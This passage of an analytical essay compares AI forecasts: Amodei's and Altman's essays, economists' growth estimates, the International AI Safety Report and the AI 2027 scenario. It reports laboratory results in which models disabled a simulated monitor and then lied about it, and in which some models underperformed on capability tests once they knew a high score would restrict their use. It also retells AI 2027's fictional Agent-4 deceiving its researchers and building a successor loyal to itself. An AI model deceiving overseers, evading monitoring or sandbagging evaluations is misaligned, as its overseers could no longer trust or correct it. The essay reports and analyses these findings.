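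Amodei allows about a year for developing a drug that works well, and expects to need "a few tries". Three tries would take three years, well within his timeframe. But a prevention trial has to run until untreated participants would have fallen ill. That took months for COVID because it was spreading so fast, but Alzheimer's develops over many years. A stronger drug reduces the number of patients a trial needs, but doesn't shorten the wait. Researchers could avoid the wait if they had a biomarker, a measurable sign that reliably predicts the disease. Amodei says that drugs against ageing will need one, and Alzheimer's prevention probably does too. But unless existing records already provide the evidence, researchers can only confirm that a biomarker predicts the disease by following people for years.

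His other medical forecasts include the prevention and treatment of nearly all natural infectious disease, a fall of 95 percent or more in cancer cases and deaths, and a doubling of the human lifespan to 150. The cancer forecast goes further than the trend he cites. Death rates have been falling by about 2 percent a year, which would produce an 87 percent fall over a century, and a 95 percent fall would take almost 150 years. The trend he cites for lifespan is even weaker evidence. Life expectancy rose from about 40 to 75 in the 20th century mostly because fewer children died, as Amodei acknowledges, so the rise gives little indication of whether medicine can slow ageing.

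### The other four areas

Amodei is about as confident about neuroscience as he is about physical disease. He expects cures or very effective treatments for most mental illness, including depression, schizophrenia and addiction. He expects these to come from new drugs, finer control of individual neurons, AI coaching, and ideas that carry over from the study of artificial neural networks. He is "very uncertain" about conditions such as psychopathy that may reflect the structure of the brain.

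Amodei is less sure about economic development, where corruption and weak institutions matter more than invention. He guesses that perhaps half of the health benefits could reach even the poorest countries within five to ten years. His "dream scenario" for the developing world is growth of 20 percent a year, half from better economic decisions and half from the spread of new technology, which he says would bring sub-Saharan Africa to China's income per person in 5 to 10 years. He puts the region's current income at $2,000 per person, which would grow at that rate to about $5,000 after five years and $12,400 after ten. Only the ten-year figure is close to China's level when he wrote, and population growth would lower it if the 20 percent refers to total output.

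Amodei sees "no strong reason" to think AI will favour democracy and peace, since it also improves propaganda and surveillance. He proposes an alliance of democracies that would secure the supply of chips, gain a military lead, and offer to share the benefits with countries that support it. He has some hope that, if democracies control the best AI, uncensored information would weaken dictators. He also suggests that AI could help courts apply the law more evenly and help people claim the public services they are owed, but he calls these ideas vague and possibly utopian.

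Amodei finds work and meaning the hardest area to predict. He is fairly relaxed about meaning, which he thinks comes mostly from relationships, and he notes that people enjoy many things they aren't the best at. Income worries him more. As long as AI can do only 90 percent of a job, the other 10 percent becomes more valuable and can keep people employed. He expects that to stop once AI is cheap and good at nearly everything. A universal basic income might then be part of the answer, but he doubts anyone has yet described the rest. He is less confident about outcomes that depend more on people agreeing to something, as one would expect from his list of limits.

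### Altman's two essays

Altman says much less about limits. In "The Intelligence Age" he argues that deep learning works, that it improves with scale, and that researchers will solve the remaining problems. He foresees triumphs that include fixing the climate and discovering "all of physics", but the only date he gives is for superintelligence, which he puts "a few thousand days" away. Two thousand days from publication would be March 2030, and four thousand would be September 2035. The technology writer M.G. Siegler, who liked the essay, noted that such vague timelines reduce the risk of under-delivering.

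*The Gentle Singularity* is more specific. Altman wrote that 2025 had brought agents able to do real cognitive work, that 2026 would likely bring systems that "figure out novel insights", and that 2027 may bring robots that do tasks in the real world. He predicted that by 2030 one person would be able to get far more done than in 2020. For 2035 he offered only examples of possibilities, such as brain-computer interfaces and the start of space colonisation. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *The Dream of a Gentle Singularity*, called the year-by-year forecast bold, apart from the hedge "may". The prediction for 2026 has come true, at least in mathematics.

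Altman describes several self-reinforcing loops. AI speeds up AI research, as Aschenbrenner also described, though Altman suggests that a decade's work might fit into as little as a month. Revenue pays for more data centres. Robots eventually build more robots and the factories that make chips, and the price of intelligence falls towards the price of electricity. With enough intelligence and energy, and good governance, Altman writes that "we can theoretically have anything else". Amodei would object to "anything", because he argues that intelligence achieves little without data. His example is high-energy physics, which Altman imagines AI solving in a single year.

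Altman also gives risk much less space. According to Axios' *Altman's hazy AI utopia* (2024), the first essay mentions disruption to jobs but does not try to answer the fear that superintelligent AI could turn on its makers. Altman does warn that scarce computing power could lead to wars and make AI a tool for the rich. His solution is to build more chips and power plants, which OpenAI needed anyway. Axios noted that the company was reportedly about to raise some $6 billion.

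In the second essay, Altman concedes that "whole classes of jobs" will disappear and that a small misalignment could do great harm across hundreds of millions of users. He proposes solving alignment and then making superintelligence cheap and widely available. He gives solving alignment one sentence of about 70 words, more than half of them about social media feeds. Ars Technica's *What the heck is wrong with our AI overlords?* (2026) summed up the thesis as "AI is all upside", which is slightly unfair but close to accurate. Altman's tone has changed since. In September 2026 he told Axios, in *Sam Altman's sobering siren*, that the next models would be "sobering for everybody".

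### The scientific evidence in 2026

Progress has been fastest in mathematics, as Amodei's framework would suggest. A proof needs no cell cultures or patients, and a computer can check it. *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy* (Carollo, Crane and colleagues, 2026), a working paper by Federal Reserve staff, cites the resolution of the Navier-Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow, as a sign that AI is already speeding up research. In November Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, proved the Riemann hypothesis with the company's model Claude, and the Lean and Mathlib communities (2026) certified the result in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis*. These results strongly support the claim that AI can supply rare ideas, but they don't show how much faster biology can go, because biologists also have to wait for experiments.

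Protein design is a step closer to medicine. *GPT-6 models demonstrate intrinsic protein-design capabilities* (OpenAI, 2026) reported that a general-purpose model, with some help from specialised models, had designed proteins that showed signs of binding to all five targets in laboratory tests. About 11 percent of the designs bound, according to *OpenAI says 11% of protein designs bound to targets* (UA.News, 2026). Designing such proteins is the second step in the Alzheimer's example, but a protein that binds to its target can still be toxic or fail to help a patient.

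Rentosertib, a drug for lung scarring that Insilico Medicine found with AI, has reached the fourth step, a Phase 3 trial, which is the large final test before a drug can go to regulators. In *Insilico Medicine Doses First Patient in GENESIS-IPF-3* (2026), the company announced that the trial began in September. The lead investigator expects approval to take three to four years if all goes well. Amodei allowed one year for the whole process, but three tries at this trial alone would take nine to twelve years at that pace. He could fairly reply that powerful AI did not produce rentosertib and that a more effective drug would need a shorter trial. So far, though, AI has sped up drug discovery much more than drug testing.

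### Why economists' growth estimates differ

The Korea Times' *From AI boom to economic bust* (2026), a column by an Oxford academic, attributes to Amodei a forecast that American growth will rise from 2 percent a year to between 10 and 15 percent. The best-known low estimate comes from Daron Acemoglu, an economist at MIT who won the Nobel Prize in 2024. Acemoglu multiplies four numbers: the share of the economy's tasks that AI could affect, the share of those worth automating, the average saving on each, and labour's share of costs. The result is the gain in *total factor productivity*, or output for a given amount of labour and capital:

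0.20 × 0.23 × 0.27 × 0.535 = 0.0066, or 0.66 percent over ten years

MIT Stone Center's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI on Productivity* presents this alongside two other estimates that use similar formulas. The economists Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel produced one, and Korinek, Jones and colleagues (2026) produced the other in *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI*, which Anthropic's own institute published.

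| Estimate | Tasks AI could affect | Share of those AI takes on | Cost saving | Productivity gain per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Acemoglu | 20% | 23% | 27% | 0.07 points |
| Aghion and Bunel | 60% | 50% | 40% | 0.68 points |
| Korinek and colleagues, modest | 20% | 20% | 26% | 0.12 points |
| Korinek and colleagues, substantial | 30% | 40% | 36% | 0.51 points |
| Korinek and colleagues, extreme | 50% | 60% | 55% | 2.10 points |

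Aghion and Bunel's estimate is about ten times Acemoglu's. Most of the gap comes from their different assumptions about how much work AI will take on, and the saving on each task accounts for only a factor of 1.5. Acemoglu's figure for that saving is also his most outdated input, since it reflects much weaker models. *Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity* (2025) updates it with later models, extrapolates ten years ahead, and estimates a gain of 20 percent. That is too high even on the paper's own inputs, because the calculation treats a 175 percent rise in productivity as a cost saving. A worker who produces 2.75 times as much per hour cuts the cost of each unit by 64 percent. The corrected gain is about 7 percent, which is close to Aghion and Bunel's figure and still assumes that firms automate every task they can.

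The formula leaves out most of what Amodei is writing about. It measures the savings from AI doing existing tasks more cheaply, but does not count discoveries that would otherwise have come decades later. The two camps disagree mainly about whether AI will speed up the production of new ideas enough to raise growth across the economy. In their extreme scenario, Korinek and colleagues assume that AI repeatedly improves itself and that businesses adopt it very quickly. According to Financial Express' *$44 trillion US economy by 2030?*, annual growth then reaches 15 percent and GDP in 2030 is 32 percent higher than without AI. In the modest scenario, the difference is 1.6 percent.

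*Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026) found that surveyed experts also disagree mainly about what highly capable AI would do to the economy, and much less about how soon it will arrive.

The usual argument for slow growth resembles Amodei's own list of limits. *Bridging Distant Ideas* (2026) reports that the economist Charles Jones, who also worked on the Anthropic scenarios, stresses "weak links", the steps in research or production that are hard to improve and so hold back the rest. The Korea Times columnist applies this to whole industries. Manufacturing, law and banking make up about 20 percent of the American economy, so doubling their productivity would raise output by only 20 percent, while care and construction would change little. But the columnist understates this gain, since 20 percent over a decade would add about 1.8 points a year and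 nearly double the current growth rate.

A low growth estimate is also compatible with great medical progress. GDP counts spending, and a cheap pill that prevented Alzheimer's would remove a great deal of spending on nursing homes.

Official figures cannot yet settle the question. American output per hour rose 2.1 percent in the year to the third quarter of 2026. The Tribune's *US labour productivity rises 3.6% in Q3 2026* (2026) puts average growth since late 2019 at 2.2 percent a year, up from 1.5 percent over the previous 12 years. Carollo and colleagues conclude that most of the improvement predates generative AI and that most firms use AI lightly or not at all. The Kansas City Fed (2026) found that industries using more AI had faster productivity growth, but differences in adoption explained less than 3 percent of the variation in how much each industry added to the national pickup.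 Growth is nowhere near 10 percent. Amodei can answer that his timeline starts only when powerful AI arrives, and others would add that new technologies spread slowly even when they work.

### How officials have used the promised benefits

Officials have repeated the general promise of growth more readily than they have cited the essays. In August 2026 Kristalina Georgieva, head of the International Monetary Fund, called AI an engine of global growth, according to UDN's *金融時報調查* ("Financial Times survey"). She was talking about investment spreading beyond the United States, a much nearer-term benefit than the cures Amodei describes. The clearest citation of either author comes from Wheeler (2024), a former chair of the Federal Communications Commission. Weeks after "The Intelligence Age" appeared, he quoted Altman's "few thousand days," which Altman had offered as good news, to warn that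 people had little time left to prepare.

The companies have also brought the argument directly to officials. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, presented the extreme growth scenario at the 2026 annual meetings of the IMF and World Bank and used it to argue that countries need to agree on rules for AI, Financial Express reported. When Michelle Bowman, the Federal Reserve's vice chair for supervision, asked Altman how AI would change the workforce, he repeated the line from his essay that "entire classes of jobs will go away" and declined to be more specific, according to News From The States. None of these officials is on record as basing a decision on the essays, so these cases do not count as instrumental use.

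Congress has to decide how to fund Social Security and Medicare, the American pension and health programmes for older people. Amodei expects better health and faster growth to radically improve their finances. Faster growth would help, but longer lives would raise the cost of pensions unless people also retired later. *How Might Fiscal Policy Respond to the Rise of Artificial Intelligence?* (Dynan, Elmendorf and Sheiner, 2026) models federal debt under several combinations of faster growth, job losses and a shift of income from workers to owners of capital. That shift matters because Social Security depends mainly on a tax on wages. Labour's share of output fell to 53 percent in the third quarter of 2026, the lowest since records began in 1947. If AI pushes it lower still, Social Security could run short of money even in a booming economy.

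## The International AI Safety Report: an assessment commissioned by governments

The governments at the Bletchley summit asked for a summary of the research that any country could use, whereas Amodei and Altman each chose their own evidence. Bengio, Mindermann and colleagues (2025) published the first full edition of the *International AI Safety Report* in January 2025, and the second followed on 3 February 2026. The British government commissioned the report and houses its secretariat in the UK AI Security Institute, according to PR Newswire's *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks* (2026).

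### Who controls the text

More than 100 experts contributed to the second edition, most of them as advisers or reviewers. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) explain in *International AI Safety Report 2026* that a team of just over 30 wrote it. Outside specialists read early drafts of each section. The writers then sent a combined draft to senior researchers, civil society groups, companies and an Expert Advisory Panel. Twenty-nine countries, the European Union, the United Nations and the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, each nominated a member of the panel. The companies included Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and OpenAI, whose products were being assessed.

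Reviewers could not remove a sentence they objected to, because the writers had full discretion over the content and took up comments "where appropriate". The writers answered to Bengio, who bears final responsibility for the report. The panel gave technical feedback and did not endorse any policy.

A disputed claim can therefore appear in the report without unanimous support. When experts disagree, the writers usually say so and look for the assumption that divides them. On jobs, some economists expect new kinds of work to replace what AI takes over, while others expect wages and employment to fall sharply. Bengio and colleagues trace much of this dispute to whether AI will eventually do nearly every task more cheaply than people can. They also give numerical estimates where these exist. In one pilot study, specialists in AI forecasting gave a median probability of 20 percent that six years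 of AI progress would soon happen in two, and skilled generalists gave 8 percent.

The report's contributors also disagree widely. Eli Lifland, a co-author of the AI 2027 scenario, informally reviewed the 2026 edition. Arvind Narayanan was a senior adviser and Sayash Kapoor was a writer, and both argue that AI will change society slowly.

The report makes no policy recommendations. Research that estimates a risk cannot settle how much of it a country should accept, and the writers note that acceptable levels may differ between regions. Stephen Clare, one of the two lead writers, told China Daily that whatever people's views on policy, a priority should be "trying to understand better this situation".

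### The findings of February 2026

The second edition sorts eight risks into malicious use, malfunctions and systemic risks, which come from the spread of AI through society. The table gives one finding for each of the eight.

| Group | Risk | Example | Strength of evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malicious use | Fake content and crime | 2.2% of people in a ten-country survey said someone had made fake intimate images of them | Many documented cases, little data on how common they are |
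| Malicious use | Manipulation | AI shifted people's answers to trivia questions by 17 points, other people by 9 | Strong in experiments, limited outside them |
| Malicious use | Cyberattacks | AI did 80–90% of the work in one real intrusion | Strong that attackers use AI, unclear whether attacks have become worse overall |
| Malicious use | Biological and chemical weapons | One model beat 94% of experts at troubleshooting virology procedures | Strong on knowledge, mixed on practical help |
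| Malfunctions | Unreliability | Models gave potentially harmful answers to 19% of medical questions in one study | Many documented failures, few standard tests for agents |
| Malfunctions | Loss of control | Models disabled simulated oversight in laboratory tests | Early signs in laboratories, wide disagreement about likelihood |
| Systemic | Jobs | About 60% of jobs in advanced economies are exposed to AI | No effect on total employment, some decline for junior workers |
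| Systemic | Human autonomy | Clinicians became about 6% worse at finding tumours unaided after months of AI support | Early and mixed, few long-term studies |

The experiments on manipulation probably overstate what AI can do outside the laboratory, because the volunteers have agreed to read the message, while a propagandist has to reach an audience that also hears other views. Of the content that social media users see flagged as misleading, only about 1 percent is classified as AI-generated. However, AI's persuasiveness increases by about 1.8 percentage points for each tenfold increase in training compute.

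To assess the risk from biological weapons, researchers test whether a novice with AI gets further than one with only the internet. They cannot lawfully ask volunteers to make a weapon, so they use harmless tasks that need similar skills, such as growing low-risk bacteria. Earlier studies found that AI gave little or no benefit, but a more recent one, using a model without the relevant safeguards, found that it helped substantially. The earlier studies had small samples and their models were soon out of date, so the newer result deserves more weight, though larger studies still need to confirm it.

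Loss of control would require an AI system that is able to escape oversight, tends to use that ability, and is deployed in a way that gives it the opportunity. Bengio and colleagues judged that the systems of 2025 lacked the necessary abilities. In the best-known experiment, researchers gave models a goal to achieve "at all costs", and some disabled a simulated monitor and then made false statements about it. Because of that instruction, the result is better evidence of ability than of any tendency to escape oversight. More immediately, models increasingly recognise when they are being tested, and some score lower on tests of dangerous skills after learning that a high score would restrict their use.

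A job counts as "exposed" if AI could do or assist with some of its tasks, so the 60 percent figure includes workers whom AI might make more valuable. After ChatGPT appeared, demand for freelance writing and translation fell, while demand for machine-learning programmers rose by 24 percent.

The executive summary is less precise than the chapters in places. According to the summary, an AI agent found 77 percent of the vulnerabilities "present in real software". The chapter on cyberattacks explains that the organisers of a competition had planted those flaws. Finding them is impressive, but the percentage does not measure how well AI finds natural flaws, because nobody knows how many of them remained.

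### Benefits and the pace of progress

The report covers benefits mainly as a reason to manage the risks well. AI already assists with medical diagnosis, teaching and scientific research. Most experiments in real workplaces found productivity gains of 15 to 30 percent, but in one study experienced programmers using AI took 19 percent longer on complex tasks while believing it had made them faster. The report contains no forecasts of cures like Amodei's, so it is a poor guide to what a country might lose by slowing AI down.

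The International AI Safety Report uses much the same inputs as Aschenbrenner to describe the pace of progress. Training compute for the largest models had grown about fivefold a year, faster than his estimate of threefold, and better algorithms had multiplied its effect by another two to six times. AI agents could complete, with 80 percent success, software tasks that take a person half an hour, and the length of tasks they could complete at that rate had doubled about every seven months. If the trend held from the end of 2025, they could complete tasks of about 58 hours, or seven working days, by the end of 2029.

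The report is inconsistent about how far computing power might grow, which matters to anyone planning power stations. Its key points give a 125-fold increase by 2030, while the text of the same chapter gives roughly 3,000-fold if the trend continues. Fivefold growth a year produces the first figure after three years and the second after five.

Instead of a single forecast, the report presents four OECD scenarios for 2030:

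- **Progress stalls.** AI does tasks that take people hours, but remains unreliable.
- **Progress slows.** AI becomes a useful assistant that still struggles to learn new skills.
- **Progress continues.** AI completes many professional tasks that take people a month.
- **Progress accelerates.** AI matches or surpasses people at cognitive work.

Bengio and colleagues call all four scenarios plausible and report little agreement about which is most likely. The first assumed that gains would halt after 2025, but the mathematical proofs of 2026 show that they continued. The other three range from a better office assistant to the automated workforce that Aschenbrenner predicted.

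### What changed between editions

The series began with the *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI (Interim Report)* (2024), which found that existing methods could not prove a system safe. It discussed technical ways to reduce risk but not legal or political ones. The full edition of January 2025 covered a wide range of harms, including bias, privacy violations, copyright infringement and environmental damage.

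By autumn the writers had concluded that one report a year was too slow. The *International AI Safety Report 2025: First Key Update* (2025), issued in October, covered how models that reason step by step had changed the outlook for biological risk, cybersecurity and human oversight. The *International AI Safety Report 2025: Second Key Update* (2025), issued in November, covered safeguards and risk management.

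The 2026 edition dropped the four subjects listed above to concentrate on "emerging risks" from the most capable models, and added the OECD scenarios and new forecasts. Its account of safety testing is more pessimistic because models had become better at spotting tests and exploiting loopholes in them. In Transformer's *Yoshua Bengio*, an interview published on launch day, Bengio said several concerns had been "only theoretical until this year".

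### The evidence dilemma

Bengio and colleagues use the term *evidence dilemma* for the choice that this uncertainty forces on governments. AI changes within months, but researchers need much longer to measure its effects. A government that acts early, on thin evidence, may adopt a useless or harmful rule, but one that waits for good evidence may act too late to prevent the damage.

Rules adopted early can become outdated, as the rules based on training compute show. Several governments decided to place extra requirements on models trained with more than a set amount of computing power. Such a threshold doesn't account for the gains developers have since made by having models use more computing power to produce their answers.

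Acting early can also be sensible, especially when the possible harm is very large and a mistake is easy to reverse. In 2025 OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind each added safeguards to some models because they could not rule out that the models would help a novice make a biological weapon. If that fear turns out to be wrong, the companies will have turned away some legitimate questions from biologists, but they can remove the safeguards.

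Waiting may also fail to produce better evidence. If models get better at recognising tests, a reassuring result next year could be less reliable than the same result today. Some measures, such as compulsory incident reports and legal protection for whistleblowers, partly avoid the dilemma by producing evidence themselves. China, the European Union and the United States have all begun to introduce such measures. They give governments earlier warning, but would not help much against a disaster not preceded by smaller incidents.

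### How governments have used the report

The first edition appeared shortly before the Paris summit of February 2025. eWeek reported that about 60 countries there signed a declaration on inclusive and sustainable AI, but the United States and the United Kingdom declined. Since the UK had commissioned the report, a government's support for one of these documents is weak evidence that it supports the other.

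The British government planned to showcase the second edition at the New Delhi summit in February 2026. Ashwini Vaishnaw, India's information technology minister, wrote one of its forewords. He praised the report's coverage of safety testing and called fair access to computing power and data "essential", a policy position that the report itself does not take.

The Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources summarises the report's findings on a government web page and names the country's panel member, Liming Zhu of the national science agency. The department notes that the report makes no recommendations, but concludes from the report's scenarios that policymakers need to "adopt appropriate risk management practices". This is a small documented case of conceptual use, since the department draws a general lesson without tying it to any measure.

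The report's influence on laws and codes is harder to trace because the same people often work on both. Bengio also chaired one of the groups that drafted the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI. Two members of the 2026 writing group, Rishi Bommasani and Scott Singer, were lead writers of California's report on frontier AI. People who work on several such projects can easily carry ideas between them without a citation. Existing rules can also influence the report. The 2026 edition describes the EU code and China's AI safety framework as examples of current practice, so a resemblance between the report and a rule may only mean that the report drew on the rule.

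Twenty-nine countries, including China, India, Brazil, Kenya, Nigeria, Saudi Arabia and Ukraine, backed the 2026 edition by nominating a panel member. Bengio confirmed that the United States, which had backed the first edition, declined to back the second. The Trump administration opposes letting international bodies write rules for AI, according to Nextgov's *US opposes global AI standards but sees value coordinating on 'real-world harms'* (2026). This opposition does not fully explain the decision, because the report contains no rules.

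This did little scientific harm, since American academics helped write the edition and American companies commented on it. The political harm is greater because the US government is now free to treat the findings as other countries' opinion, and about 64 percent of the notable models of 2024 came from the United States.

### The UN panel and Guterres's call for a framework

The United Nations has since set up a body with a broader remit, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI. The General Assembly appointed its 40 members, who include Bengio and the journalist Maria Ressa. They serve in a personal capacity, independent of governments, companies and the UN itself, as UN secretary-general António Guterres (2026) told them in *AI panel races against time*. He asked them to study effects across whole societies as well as the most advanced systems. This includes some topics that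 Bengio's writers dropped, and they cited the UN panel when explaining their narrower scope.

The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI first met on 3 March 2026, and Guterres presented its work on 1 July. Its *Preliminary Report* was ready for the first Global Dialogue on AI Governance in Geneva that month, to which the UN invited all 193 member states. The report informed the discussions, according to Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (2026). Guterres drew a political conclusion when he presented the panel's work, telling governments "do not wait", as Gokmen (2026) reported in *UN chief urges countries to push for joint AI rules without delay*.

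On 23 November, at the close of a special summit on AI safety in Barbados, Guterres went further and asked countries to agree within a year on a global framework for managing AI risks, with independent and credible oversight. They could begin with safety measures, a testing regime and basic requirements for oversight, according to The Express Tribune's *UN chief calls for AI risk management framework within a year* (2026). Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026) reported that he also wanted countries to share information about serious incidents and near misses. The summit's declaration put more emphasis on money, calling for investment in AI capacity in poorer countries.

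Incident reporting and independent testing would fill gaps that the International AI Safety Report had identified. But Guterres had spoken favourably of an international AI watchdog in June 2023, before the Bletchley summit. The scientific reports may have given him better arguments and a reason for urgency, but he already held the position. The American objection to international rules is a much bigger obstacle to a framework than it was to a scientific summary.

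### Criticisms and the comparison with climate science

The writers partly accepted the criticism that the report was too slow when they began issuing updates. The 2026 edition covers research published before December 2025, and parts of it were soon out of date. It reported that most experts thought AI could not solve mathematical problems requiring novel insight, and nine months later Alpöge and Claude had proved the Riemann hypothesis. More frequent updates would help with such claims. The analysis of how harms occur and what researchers have failed to measure should stay useful for longer.

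The cautious wording is harder to fix. A minister who reads that "some" experts fear human extinction and "others" find it implausible cannot tell whether the split is even or 95 to 5. One defence is that a headcount would depend on who was counted, and that explaining the disagreement is more useful than averaging it. This works well where the International AI Safety Report identifies the assumption in dispute, as it does for jobs. It is weaker for loss of control, because there the report attributes the disagreement to different views of future capabilities, behaviour and deployment, which cover almost everything relevant to the risk.

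Critics have also attacked the report's choice of risks and remedies. *AI Safety is Stuck in Technical Terms* (2025) objects that the first edition focused mainly on technical fixes and that a system can be reliable without being safe. A hospital's software can work as designed and still harm patients if overworked staff stop checking its advice. The 2026 edition partly addresses this with chapters on company practices and on society's ability to absorb shocks. However, its narrower scope leaves out bias and privacy, which affect people now. Vaishnaw's foreword lists concentration of power among the report's subjects, yet none of the eight risk sections is devoted to it.

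Supporters of a scientific panel often point to the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), and the UN modelled its AI panel partly on it, according to TRT World's *UN steps in to help governments regulate AI as fears grow*. Bengio's report shares the IPCC's basic method, in which experts review published research and leave policy to governments. The main difference is that governments approve the IPCC's summaries for policymakers line by line, so they cannot easily disown the wording later, while no government has to approve the wording of the AI report. This lets the writers finish in a year, whereas the last full round of IPCC reports took about eight, but it also gives the findings less authority in a negotiation.

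Climate scientists also have better access to what they study. Anyone with the right instruments can measure carbon dioxide in the air, and thousands of stations record temperatures. A few companies hold much of the evidence about advanced AI, and they decide what to disclose about their training data, safety tests and unreleased models. Bengio's writers can summarise what the companies publish but cannot demand the rest.

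## AI 2027: a dated scenario and its forecasts

On 3 April 2025, a small nonprofit called the AI Futures Project published *AI 2027*, a month-by-month scenario in which superintelligence arrives in December 2027 (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025). *AI 2027* calls it "strikingly plausible" that superintelligence could arrive by the end of the decade. The International AI Safety Report, whose second edition came out ten months later, describes four possible futures and does not choose between them.

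The lead author, Daniel Kokotajlo, had worked on OpenAI's governance team, where he wrote internal reports on how a race to AGI might unfold. He left in 2024 because he thought the company was acting recklessly, according to The Star's *This AI forecast predicts storms ahead* (2025). Kokotajlo and colleagues say that an essay he wrote in 2021 predicted export controls on AI chips and training runs costing $100 million, but that it also got many things wrong.

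His co-author Eli Lifland ranks first on the leaderboard of a forecasting project at RAND, an American research institute. Thomas Larsen had run a group that advises policymakers, according to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*. Romeo Dean was a Harvard student who specialised in AI hardware. The fifth author, the blogger Scott Alexander, rewrote their material to make it more fun to read.

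### The story and its two endings

The story follows OpenBrain, a fictional company representing whichever American developer leads. OpenBrain uses each of its models to help build the next one, so research keeps getting faster. The supporting forecasts give a *progress multiplier* for each stage, which is how many times faster algorithms improve than they would if people worked without AI.

| Date in the story | Stage | Progress multiplier |
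|---|---|---|
| Early 2026 | AI agents do much of the routine coding | 1.5 |
| March 2027 | Superhuman coder: AI does the work of the company's best programmers, faster and more cheaply | 5 |
| August 2027 | Superhuman AI researcher: AI matches the best people at every part of AI research | 25 |
| November 2027 | AI is far better at AI research than any person | 250 |
| December 2027 | Superintelligence | 2,000 |

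In February 2027 Chinese spies steal one of OpenBrain's models, which leaves the company only a few months ahead. That autumn its researchers find signs that their newest model, Agent-4, has been deceiving them, and someone leaks a memo about it. A committee of company managers and government officials has to decide whether to keep using Agent-4.

In the "race" ending, the committee carries on because China is so close behind. Agent-4 designs a successor that is loyal to Agent-4 rather than to people. The successor wins the trust of political leaders, makes a sham peace deal with its Chinese counterpart, and in 2030 kills nearly everyone with biological weapons. In the "slowdown" ending, the committee shuts Agent-4 down and the researchers go back to models whose reasoning they can read. They build a superintelligence that obeys its overseers, and the United States and China make a deal.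 Humanity prospers, but a handful of people control the most powerful technology in the world. 80,000 Hours' *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending* calls this an irreversible concentration of power, so the authors wanted neither ending.

### From a task length to a date

The date of the superhuman coder rests mainly on measurements by METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models. METR times skilled people on software tasks, gives the same tasks to a model, and finds the length of task at which the model succeeds half the time, or 80 percent of the time. This length is the model's *time horizon*. It has grown roughly exponentially, so a forecaster can extend the trend to the length at which AI could replace programmers:

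months to wait = doubling time × log₂(required length ÷ starting length)

The International AI Safety Report put the 80 percent horizon at about half an hour at the end of 2025. In April 2026 Kokotajlo thought AI would need a horizon of one year of work, or about 2,000 hours, and that the horizon was doubling every four months. That is a 4,000-fold increase from half an hour, which takes 12 doublings. At four months each, the doublings take 48 months, so AI would reach that horizon at the end of 2029.

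The answer changes a good deal with the inputs. Each column below starts at the end of 2025.

| Doubling time | 30 minutes to 1 year of work | 2 hours to 1 year of work | 30 minutes to 3 years of work |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 months | End of 2029 | April 2029 | July 2030 |
| 5.5 months | June 2031 | July 2030 | March 2032 |
| 7 months | End of 2032 | October 2031 | November 2033 |

Quadrupling the starting length removes two doublings, or 8 to 14 months. Lengthening the doubling time from four months to seven adds three years or more in two of the columns, and two and a half in the other. The required length is the hardest input to defend, because nobody has seen an AI replace a company's programmers and measured its horizon at the time.

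None of these dates is in 2027. Kokotajlo and colleagues reached 2027 by assuming that the doubling time would shrink. They expected AI to speed up the research that improves AI, and they thought a model that can already manage a one-month project might need few new skills to manage a two-month one. If the first doubling takes four months and each later one takes 10 percent less time than the one before, the same 12 doublings take 29 months instead of 48, and the date moves from the end of 2029 to May 2028.

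### How the multiplier shortens the rest

The pace of the second half of the story depends on the multiplier. The forecasters estimate how long people would need to get from one stage to the next without AI, then divide by the multiplier, which rises along the way. A step that would take people ten years takes two years at a multiplier of 5 and less than five months at a multiplier of 25. The story can therefore fit what might otherwise be many decades of research into nine months.

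Both numbers are guesses. People have never built a superintelligence unaided, so there is no record of how long it takes, and even today's multiplier is in dispute. AI Futures Project lists several estimates of a narrower quantity, the speedup that AI gives to programmers. A METR study found a speedup of 1.04 to 1.2 times, which METR thought was too low because programmers who found AI useful were less willing to take part. Anthropic's staff gave an average of 4 times in an internal survey in April 2026, and Kokotajlo settled on 2.

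Faster programmers also do not speed up research by the same factor, because experiments are a bottleneck, as Aschenbrenner's critics pointed out. The group has since partly accepted this. Its model now includes the time needed to train a new AI before anyone can benefit from a better algorithm, which makes the fastest versions of the scenario less likely.

In the summer of 2026 the group also began using the programmers' speedup to forecast the date. It extrapolates the speedup minus one, because a speedup of 1 means that AI is no help. Kokotajlo thought this quantity was doubling every five months, and that AI could replace programmers once the speedup reached 20. Going from a speedup of 2 to 20 is a rise from 1 to 19 after the subtraction, which takes 4.25 doublings, or 21 months, and gives a date of spring 2028. Starting from METR's upper figure of 1.2 instead gives spring 2029. Starting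 from the Anthropic survey's 4, with the 3.5-month doubling time the group derived from Anthropic's surveys, gives spring 2027.

### The technical criticism and the moving dates

The best-known critique of the timelines model came in June 2025 from a physicist who blogs as titotal. He objected mainly to the assumption that each doubling of task length takes less time than the last. If the first doubling takes four months and each later one takes 10 percent less time than the one before, all possible doublings add up to only 40 months. The task length then becomes infinite in April 2029, however capable AI is at the start. Starting from a horizon of one minute instead of thirty would delay the one-year horizon by almost 20 months if doubling times were constant, but by less than five if they shrink. The date therefore depends largely on the assumed curve, and METR's measurements matter much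 less than they seem to.

Lifland accepted some of the corrections and changed the model, but he defended the assumption that progress would accelerate. That assumption is reasonable, and steady exponential growth is an assumption too, but a few years of data cannot show how fast doubling times will shrink, or whether they will shrink at all. The group now largely agrees, listing "huge weaknesses" in the time-horizon method: it isn't clear that any finite task length corresponds to replacing programmers, and disagreement over the shape of the curve can produce vastly different forecasts.

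The group responded by adding two more methods, the speedup calculation and a similar one based on AI companies' revenue. All three methods gave similar dates, which made Kokotajlo somewhat more confident. This agreement is weak evidence, because the same few people chose the inputs for all three. They acknowledge that they may have leaned towards confirming their existing views, and that Lifland saw the results of the simple speedup model before settling on his own inputs for it.

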